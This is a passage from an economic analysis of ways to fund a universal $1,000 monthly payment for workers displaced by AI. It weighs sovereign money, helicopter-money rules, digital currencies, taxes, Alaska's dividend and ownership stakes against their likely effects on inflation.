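In the last row, real growth of 14% a year with 2% inflation would pay for the whole $1,000 a month from the first year. Such growth would be extremely fast by historical standards, though it is only about half of what Musk predicts. Sovereign money is therefore the version of the proposal in which an AI boom could finance a large universal payment.

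But it requires people to leave $10.4 trillion in savings and similar accounts that pay nothing. Many hold those accounts for the interest, and interest rates would probably be high in a boom. If the state paid interest to keep these deposits, they would become like reserves, and the state would gain only the difference between growth and the interest rate. The middle row is a safer guide, since people already accept little or no interest on money they use for payments, though the inflation tax would still give them a reason to hold less of it.

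Most of the gain comes out of bank lending. Banks now hold $17.7 trillion in these two kinds of deposits. At 5% growth, they receive about $880 billion of new deposits a year, which can fund loans and bond purchases. Under sovereign money, that funding would go to the Treasury and then to households as checks. Banks would have to replace it by offering savers a better return, so Ben's car loan would cost more, and some borrowers would get no loan.

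The changeover would also bring a one-time gain of $14.7 trillion. If the state took over the $17.7 trillion of deposits, banks would owe it that sum, less the $3.0 trillion they already hold in reserves. As borrowers repaid their loans, banks could pay the state, and the state could send every adult $1,000 a month for about four and a half years without adding to the money supply. This would remove $14.7 trillion of funding from the credit system. The state could avoid that by lending the money back to the banks, but then it could not spend it on checks.

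Supporters of sovereign money answer that savers would still finance good loans, and that people's payment accounts would be safe if a bank failed. They also blame credit booms on banks' freedom to create money. These are serious arguments, but they concern financial stability and don't reduce the lost funding. Banks and other firms would also have a strong incentive to invent accounts that worked like money without legally being money, and every dollar that moved into them would reduce the amount the state could issue. No rich country has tried the system in recent decades, and Swiss voters rejected it in 2018 by about three to one.

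### Ellen Brown's version for AI

Brown's 2026 series on the "abundance paradigm" applies the idea of state-issued money to AI. She expects people to lose their wages to machines, leaving "too many goods and not enough money" to buy them. The Treasury would issue interest-free money, as Abraham Lincoln's government did with greenbacks during the Civil War, and distribute it to everyone. The money supply would grow in proportion to the goods that AI and robots produce.

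That last condition amounts to the limit in this section's formula, but Brown does not propose a payment amount or calculate the maximum. Broad money grew by $1.26 trillion, or 5.7%, in the year to September 2026. If the Treasury, rather than banks, had created all of it, each adult could have received $390 a month. Brown describes how banks create nearly all money when they lend, but she doesn't call for stopping them. As long as they continue, the Treasury can issue only the part of the limit that banks don't use.

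Brown wants to bypass the Fed because it pays interest on reserves, which uses up the profits it would otherwise return to the Treasury. She is right about the cost, but money issued by the Treasury would lead to the same problem. Once recipients deposited it, the Fed would have to pay interest on banks' extra balances, force banks to hold them without interest, or let interest rates fall to zero, as Borio and Disyatat describe.

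She also argues that the existing debt can never be repaid, because banks create the money they lend but not the interest due on it. But if Ben pays his bank $500 in interest, the bank spends much of it on wages and dividends, and the people who receive that money can buy things from Ben. The same dollars can therefore pay interest many times over. Debts can still grow faster than incomes, depending on interest rates and deficits.

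Brown's historical precedent is mixed. Greenbacks helped pay for the Civil War, but prices in the North rose by roughly 80% during it, partly because of shortages. She acknowledges that the American colonies tended to print too much paper money, but expects AI to create the opposite danger.

The part of her series most likely to raise the limit is the third article, reposted as Transcend's *The Abundance Paradigm* (2026), which is about a digital dollar that protects users' privacy. If people held this digital currency as they hold banknotes, without interest, the Treasury could issue more than the $38 a month in the first table. But each dollar people moved out of a bank account to hold it would leave that bank with a dollar less to lend, unless the state lent it back.

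### One large transfer and a yearly one

The pandemic laws of December 2020 and March 2021 were worth 13% of GDP, and the Georgia estimate implies that they raised prices by about 2.5% over two years. Annual payments of 10% of GDP would match that 13% after sixteen months and reach about 100% of GDP after ten years.

At an inflation multiplier of 0.19, a payment worth a tenth of GDP adds 1.9% to prices. If each payment had the same effect, ten annual payments would add 1.9 points to inflation each year, which many people might accept in exchange for $1,000 a month.

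The figure is too low partly because 0.19 counts only the first two years after the news. Traders expected prices to be 0.77% higher after ten years, twice the two-year effect. With yearly payments, the delayed effects of earlier payments would add to the initial effects of later ones. Counting the full ten-year response gives 0.37 for each 1% of GDP, or 3.7 points of extra inflation a year once the effects fully overlap.

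Even the 3.7 figure depends on traders' belief in 2021 that taxes would eventually cover most of the spending. They could not believe that about a permanent income paid in money that the Fed never withdraws. In the fiscal theory's formula, with debt about equal to GDP, an unfunded payment of 10% of GDP raises prices by around 10%. Repeating the payment every year would raise prices by that much each year, and by more once lenders expected the payments and demanded higher interest.

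A rough calculation from the money supply gives a similar answer. A tenth of GDP is $3.2 trillion, and creating that much each year would add nearly 14% a year to broad money of $23.4 trillion. With steady velocity and 3% real growth, prices would rise by about 10% a year if banks created no deposits of their own, and by about 16% if banks kept adding to the money supply at the pace of the year to September 2026.

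All of these figures assume that the Fed does not raise interest rates in response. If it did, inflation would be lower. The multiplier is also a poor guide to a program this large. Ten years of payments would be almost fifty times the size of the Georgia news, compared with six times for the two pandemic laws. The economy might also have plenty of idle workers in some of those years and none in others.

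Most of the inflation could come after the first year. Traders expected the Georgia news to raise prices by 0.28% after one year, which scales to about 1.3% for a program worth a tenth of GDP. An ordinary rise in gasoline prices can have as large an effect, so a Congress that judged the program by its first twelve months could underestimate the inflation it would cause.

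## Rules for money-financed payments, and other ways to fund them

Congress could prepare for delayed inflation by passing a law, before the first payment, that specifies when payments must shrink or stop. Economists have proposed several such rules, mostly for recessions. The rules are harder to apply to a regular income than to a one-time check, because people may be living on the money when inflation rises.

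### An account that only the Fed can fill

Ben Bernanke proposed the best-known rule in 2016, in Brookings' *What tools does the Fed have left?*. Congress would create a special Treasury account at the Fed, which would normally be empty. If the Fed's policy committee judged that it could not reach its employment and inflation goals by other means, the Fed would create money and put it in the account, perhaps up to a legal limit. Congress and the president would decide how to spend the money, for example on a tax rebate or public works. They could also choose not to spend it, and the Fed could take back any unspent money after a set time.

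At 4%, the Fed would pay banks $4 billion a year in interest on the reserves from a $100 billion program. Bernanke would recover that interest with a permanent levy on banks, charged on something like their total liabilities. This is close to Turner's proposal for reserves that pay no interest, and Borio and Disyatat's objection to taxing banks also applies to it. The levy would be tolerable after one program, but with payments of $1,000 a month to every adult, it would grow by about $130 billion each year and within about three years would exceed the annual profits of all American banks.

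Under this rule, the Fed can stop funding payments by not refilling the account, so it never has to cut anything. Households keep the rebates they got and have no reason to expect more. Bernanke recommends the scheme only for a severe shortage of demand, so with American inflation at 3.7%, the account would be empty today, and people who had lost their work to AI would get nothing from it.

The rule limits Congress but relies on the Fed's forecasts. In early 2021 most Fed officials expected inflation to fade, so the committee might well have filled the account for the third round of checks too.

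Scott Sumner, in The Money Illusion's *Bernanke on helicopter money*, suggests keeping helicopter drops as a fallback. If people knew the Fed could resort to a drop, they might believe its promise to raise inflation, and the Fed would never need to make the drop.

### An emergency facility with an exit

In *Dealing with the next downturn*, a paper for the asset manager BlackRock, Bartsch, Boivin and colleagues (2019) proposed a rule with an explicit inflation condition. The group included Stanley Fischer, a former vice chair of the Fed. They expected interest rates to be too low for cuts to counter the next recession, so central-bank money would have to reach spenders more directly. But they warned that without clear limits this could lead to uncontrolled government spending.

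BlackRock's *Dealing with the next downturn* proposes a standing emergency fiscal facility. The law would define an emergency, the government and the central bank would have a joint inflation objective, and there would be a quick way to spend the money. The facility would be permanent but would operate only when the central bank had run out of room to cut rates and inflation was expected to stay too low. Under rules set in advance, the payments would end once inflation was back on track.

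U.S. inflation was 1.7% in February 2021 and the Fed's policy rate was near zero, so the facility might have been open when Congress passed the American Rescue Plan. By the time the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 4.2% inflation for April, most of the third round of checks had gone out, so an exit condition could have stopped only the remaining payments.

Even those would stop late because, if the market reaction to the Georgia runoffs is typical, only about a third of a payment's effect on prices shows up within a year.

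The BlackRock group's warning about limits soon became relevant. *Policy revolution*, which Bartsch, Boivin and colleagues wrote after the first months of the pandemic, said that policy had changed radically in three months and was a "slippery slope" without guardrails and a clear exit.

### Accounts at the central bank

Households can hold banknotes but cannot have an account at the Fed. A central-bank digital currency could give them one, and the Fed could then pay people directly. In 2020 the economists Julia Coronado and Simon Potter suggested that Congress set an amount and give every household special bonds for it in advance. In a recession, the Fed would decide when to buy the bonds and credit the households' digital accounts.

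This would mainly save time, but in 2020 the IRS paid almost everyone within a few weeks. Slow payment did not cause the inflation of 2021.

Digital accounts would also let the government defer part of a payment. It could pay $1,000 a month but lock $300 of it while inflation was high. John Maynard Keynes proposed something similar for British wages in 1940, to limit wartime demand without taking the money away for good. Deferral is fairer than a cut for people with other income, but a household that needs the whole $1,000 for rent and food would still be unable to cover them.

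In another design, no one has the power to decide the size of the payment. *Democratic Value and Money for Decentralized Digital Society* (2020) describes a digital currency with a built-in basic income, set as a fixed share of the currency's total value. The share is based on a working life of about 50 years, which suggests roughly a fiftieth a year. If such a currency replaced all $23.4 trillion of American broad money, the payments would total $468 billion a year, or $144 a month for each adult. They could not grow out of control, because they would dilute the currency by the same 2% every year. But if people stopped using the currency, it would lose value and the payments would buy less.

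An American version is unlikely soon. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to create a central-bank digital currency.

### A basic income that moves with inflation

Derek Van Gorder and Alex Howlett want a rule for a permanent payment. Van Gorder's personal page describes basic income more as a tool of economic policy than as a safety net. *There's Only One Way to Pay for a Basic Income*, from the Greshm Institute, a think tank he helped found, argues that only an economy with enough goods for people to buy can support a basic income.

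Passages quoted in Suncho's forum thread *Calibrated Basic Income by Derek Van Gorder* propose that the government start a basic income at any amount above zero and raise it gradually until it found the highest level the economy could sustain, while the central bank tightened policy. Suppose the payment starts at $10 a month and rises by $10 every month. Each increase adds to household spending, and the Fed raises interest rates enough to reduce other people's borrowing by a similar amount. Total spending stays level, and the money supply need not grow.

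This is deliberate monetary offset, and it could hold inflation at 2%, but borrowers would pay for it through higher interest rates. A payment of $1,000 a month is worth a tenth of GDP, and if people spent 80% of it, other spending would have to fall by 8% of GDP unless output rose. All private investment in buildings, equipment and software is a little under a fifth of GDP, so higher rates would have to remove about two fifths of it, or an equivalent amount of spending on cars and other goods bought on credit. A commenter in the thread adds that young people from poor families need mortgages to buy a home, while richer ones can do without. Another asks what happens if the highest sustainable payment turns out to be $10.

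Starting the payment low and raising it slowly is still a good idea. The government would find out how prices respond before anyone depended on a large payment, and it would never have to guess how much AI will produce.

An earlier proposal, *Universal Basic Income* (2019), would leave the payment entirely to the Fed, which would set it based on its inflation projections. The payment would rise while inflation was below target and eventually fall to zero if inflation stayed above target. The proposal is meant for rich countries with very low inflation, such as Japan at the time, and the paper warns that a basic income could be disastrous where inflation is already high.

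### Cutting an income that people live on

Suppose Ana has lost her job to AI and lives on a payment of $1,000 a month, which the law cuts by 10% for every percentage point of inflation above 2%. The table applies this invented rule to actual American inflation.

| Month | Inflation over 12 months | Ana's payment | What it buys, in June 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.6% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
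| June 2021 | 5.4% | $660 | $626 |
| June 2022 | 9.1% | $290 | $252 |
| June 2023 | 3.0% | $900 | $760 |

The rule might have prevented some of that inflation, because the cuts would have reduced demand. But cutting everyone's payment from $1,000 to $290 would take 7% of GDP out of household income in two years, which could easily cause a deep recession. The rule would also cut Ana's payment after an energy shock like the one in March 2026, even though her spending didn't cause the shock and her bills would be higher.

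Emergency aid avoids this problem because it replaces income for a limited time. People who received the 2020 checks mostly went back to work, and many had savings left when the payments ended. Friedman's helicopter drop happened only once, but Ana would have signed a lease expecting money every month.

Congress could still cut the payments. In the law review article *COVID and the Great Retrenchment*, Bagenstos (2026) notes that the pandemic expansions of federal benefits had very good effects and that recipients liked them, yet Congress reversed nearly all of them within a few years. Their designers had expected people to come to rely on the programs and resist cuts. Bagenstos concludes that universal benefits are less durable than many believed, particularly in their early years, partly because employers have strong reasons to oppose benefits that give workers more bargaining power.

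This weakens the argument that an unfunded income would be politically impossible to stop. It also makes the income less secure for recipients, since a future Congress could end it for reasons unrelated to inflation. The program would probably be harder to repeal after twenty years than after one.

Under a more workable rule, taxes would fund a fixed payment that people could live on, and new money would fund a small supplement that the Fed could reduce or suspend. Currency growth could support a supplement of only about $20 to $40 a month, so no one would lose their home if the Fed suspended it. The government would have to fund nearly all of the total payment in other ways.

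### Why a tax-funded transfer can still raise prices

Supporters of basic income often say that funding it with taxes removes the risk of inflation. In *Will Guaranteed Livable Basic Income Cause Inflation?*, a paper from a Canadian senator's office, Pate (2023) argues that basic income is unlikely to cause inflation because it redistributes money instead of creating it.

But the same dollars can be spent more often. Total spending rises if a tax takes money from people who save half of each extra dollar and gives it to people who spend nearly all of it. The table uses the earlier figures, in which workers spend 95% of their income and owners of companies and land spend 50%. Each row shows what happens when workers who have lost their jobs get $1,000.

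| Source of the $1,000 | Fall in taxpayers' spending | Rise in recipients' spending | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money | $0 | $950 | +$950 |
| Tax on owners' income | $500 | $950 | +$450 |
| Same tax rate on all income before AI | $770 | $950 | +$180 |
| Same tax rate on all consumption before AI | $833 | $950 | +$117 |

A program worth a tenth of GDP and funded by a tax on owners would therefore add about 4.5% of GDP to demand. If the economy had no spare capacity and the money supply didn't grow any faster, the price of a basket in the small economy would rise from $100 to about $104.50. It would then stay there, because the next year's tax and payment would only move the same sum again, whereas money-financed payments add new money every year.

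The Fed could prevent even the one-time rise in prices by keeping interest rates somewhat higher for as long as the program lasted, though it might welcome the extra demand in a slump caused by AI.

Funding the payments with **taxes on consumption** adds least to demand, but it raises shop prices directly. American households' spending is about two thirds of GDP, so raising a tenth of GDP takes a tax of about 15%. If sellers pass it on in full, consumer prices rise by 15% once. An indexed payment would protect the people who receive it, but not those living on savings. In Luduvice's (2019) model of the US economy, paying $1,000 a month requires a large increase in the consumption tax and lowers output because people work less.

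**Taxes on income.** *Universal Basic Income in an Entrepreneurial Economy* (Awal and Hashmi, 2025) studies a smaller payment of $10,000 a year. In its model, the payment costs an additional 7.8% of GDP and income taxes have to rise by 43%, so someone who paid 20% of their income would pay about 29%. Inequality falls a lot, but people are on average as much worse off as if their consumption had been cut by 6.2%. The model includes business owners, who do much of the country's investing and have less to invest after the tax.

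Neither model can settle how the payments would affect inflation. The Jain Family Institute's *A Critical Review of Macroeconomic Models for Guaranteed Income* (2021) notes that models of this type describe the long run, with wages and interest rates already adjusted for inflation, so they do not show how prices change when the payments begin.

A common worry is that these payments would raise rents, but the effect seems to depend on where the money comes from. Phenomenal World describes a model of New York City in which a progressive income tax funds a basic income and housing costs do not jump. A likely reason is that the tax leaves richer residents with less to bid for apartments, whereas payments made with new money would not force anyone to bid less.

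**Taxes on AI companies.** Representative Greg Casar argued in The American Prospect for taxing AI, saying that otherwise a few investors and executives will collect the gains while other people lose their jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, described in Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026). The bill would also create a new system for regulating the technology industry.

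The $3.24 trillion a year needed to pay every adult $1,000 a month is several times the combined profits of the largest American technology companies. A heavy tax on those companies now would mostly reduce data center construction. That would hold down prices by leaving more electricians and power equipment for everyone else, but it would also delay the output that is supposed to make the payments affordable. A tax that rose with AI profits would avoid part of that conflict, but it would raise little in the first years.

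### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The state invests part of its oil royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund and pays the dividend from the fund's earnings. The dividend is around $2,000 a person, or an average of $3,900 a household, according to Peck (2023), *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*

The money for Alaska's dividend comes from oil buyers and companies around the world, so Alaskans can spend it without anyone in the state spending less. That should push up local prices. In *Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a mix of other states weighted to resemble it before the first dividend. They found some signs of higher prices, but no mix matched Alaska well, probably because its inflation was unusual around 1982. The evidence is therefore too weak to show whether the dividend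 raised prices.

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Employment did better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell outside the state, which suggests that dividend spending created jobs and offset any tendency to work less.

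The dividend also varies a lot. It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaskans can manage a drop like that because the dividend comes to less than $300 a month even in a good year and nearly everyone has other income, but the same percentage cut would be a disaster for Ana.

A national fund that paid out 4% of its value a year would need $13.5 trillion to give each adult $2,000 a year, and $81 trillion, two and a half times GDP, to give each adult $1,000 a month. Alaska had oil revenue to save, but the federal government runs large deficits. It could borrow to buy shares and keep any returns above its interest costs, but in a bad decade it would lose money. The Fed could instead create money to buy the shares. The sellers would then hold new deposits, as bond sellers did after the Fed's bond purchases, and households would get nothing until the dividends arrived.

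You can't tell much about how a payment is funded from the word "dividend." In September 2026 President Trump promised $5,000 to every adult citizen if Republicans kept both houses of Congress, which they did not. The White House compared this to a successful company returning cash to shareholders. *Against Trump's $5,000 'Dividend'* (The Patriot Post, 2026) points out that the plan would have cost more than $1.2 trillion, while tariffs were bringing in about $200 billion and the annual deficit was around $2 trillion. It would have been a fourth round of stimulus checks, larger than any of the first three. At the inflation multiplier from the Georgia runoffs, it would have raised prices by about 0.7% over two years.

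### Ownership stakes in AI

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, used to favor a universal basic income. He and the company now favor giving people a stake in AI itself. In an interview quoted in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026), Altman said he wanted "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", which would grow in value over time. He called this universal basic wealth.

Stakes have an advantage over Musk's checks in timing. A dividend can rise only after companies have earned profits, usually by selling something, so the payments would tend to grow along with output. If AI disappointed, the payments would be small, and no government would have promised larger ones. The central bank would not have to create money to fund them.

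The same feature makes stakes a poor replacement for a lost wage. A company that puts all its cash into data centers pays no dividends, so Ana would have to sell her shares to pay the rent, possibly when share prices were low. Households typically spend only a few cents more a year for each extra dollar of wealth. A $10,000 stake might add $300 to $500 to a household's yearly spending, which would do little to raise prices or to support demand in a slump.

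If people could sell their shares freely, those who needed cash would sell to those who had it, and ownership would become concentrated again. If they couldn't sell, the stake would work much like a claim on a public fund. The shares also have to come from their present owners. Taking them is a tax on capital, and buying them requires taxes, debt or new money.

*Beyond Redistribution*, from the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, argues that technology leaders like basic income because the state then bears the social costs of automation while a few companies keep the technology and the data. Ownership stakes in those companies would partly address this complaint by spreading the profits more widely, but unless the stakes came with enough votes, the same people would still decide how the companies use AI.

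### The objections of Bandoch and Corinth

In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (2026), Joshua Bandoch of the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Kevin Corinth of the American Enterprise Institute urge the new Democratic Congress to reject basic income in any form. Both institutes favor free markets. Bandoch and Corinth fear that an alliance of Democrats and technology companies will create a permanent entitlement that costs trillions of dollars a year, revives inflation and weakens the incentive to work. They would rather spend on work incentives, training and apprenticeships.

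The critics are right about the cost. Supporters can answer that inflation depends on how the payments are funded, and that a tax-funded payment raises prices once, by a limited amount, if the Fed lets it. Musk can't give this answer because he has proposed no tax to pay for the checks.

Andrew Yang, who made basic income the center of a presidential campaign, told CNBC that the pandemic checks were too small and brief to matter much to inflation, because people had long since spent the money and inflation was still rising (Fortune, 2022). He has a point about size, but households were still drawing down their pandemic savings when he spoke. And if the checks did little harm because they were brief, that doesn't show that permanent payments would be safe.

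The evidence on how cash payments affect work is mixed. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomized trials with published results on employment, the share of people with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, found in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programs. That figure gives small pilots as much weight as large ones, and some of the evidence is self-reported by participants.

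However, one of the largest trials found that cash payments reduced work by one to two hours a week. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 people in two states who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The reduction was modest, but everyone in the trial knew the money would end, so few had reason to give up a career, as some might with a lifetime income.

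Supporters can reply that it matters little if people work less when AI does the work instead. That reply becomes stronger as AI takes over more jobs. So does their objection to relying on training, since an apprenticeship is worth little in a trade that AI is about to enter. But in late 2026 most people still have jobs, and an income large enough to replace wages would lead some of them to quit work that AI cannot yet do.
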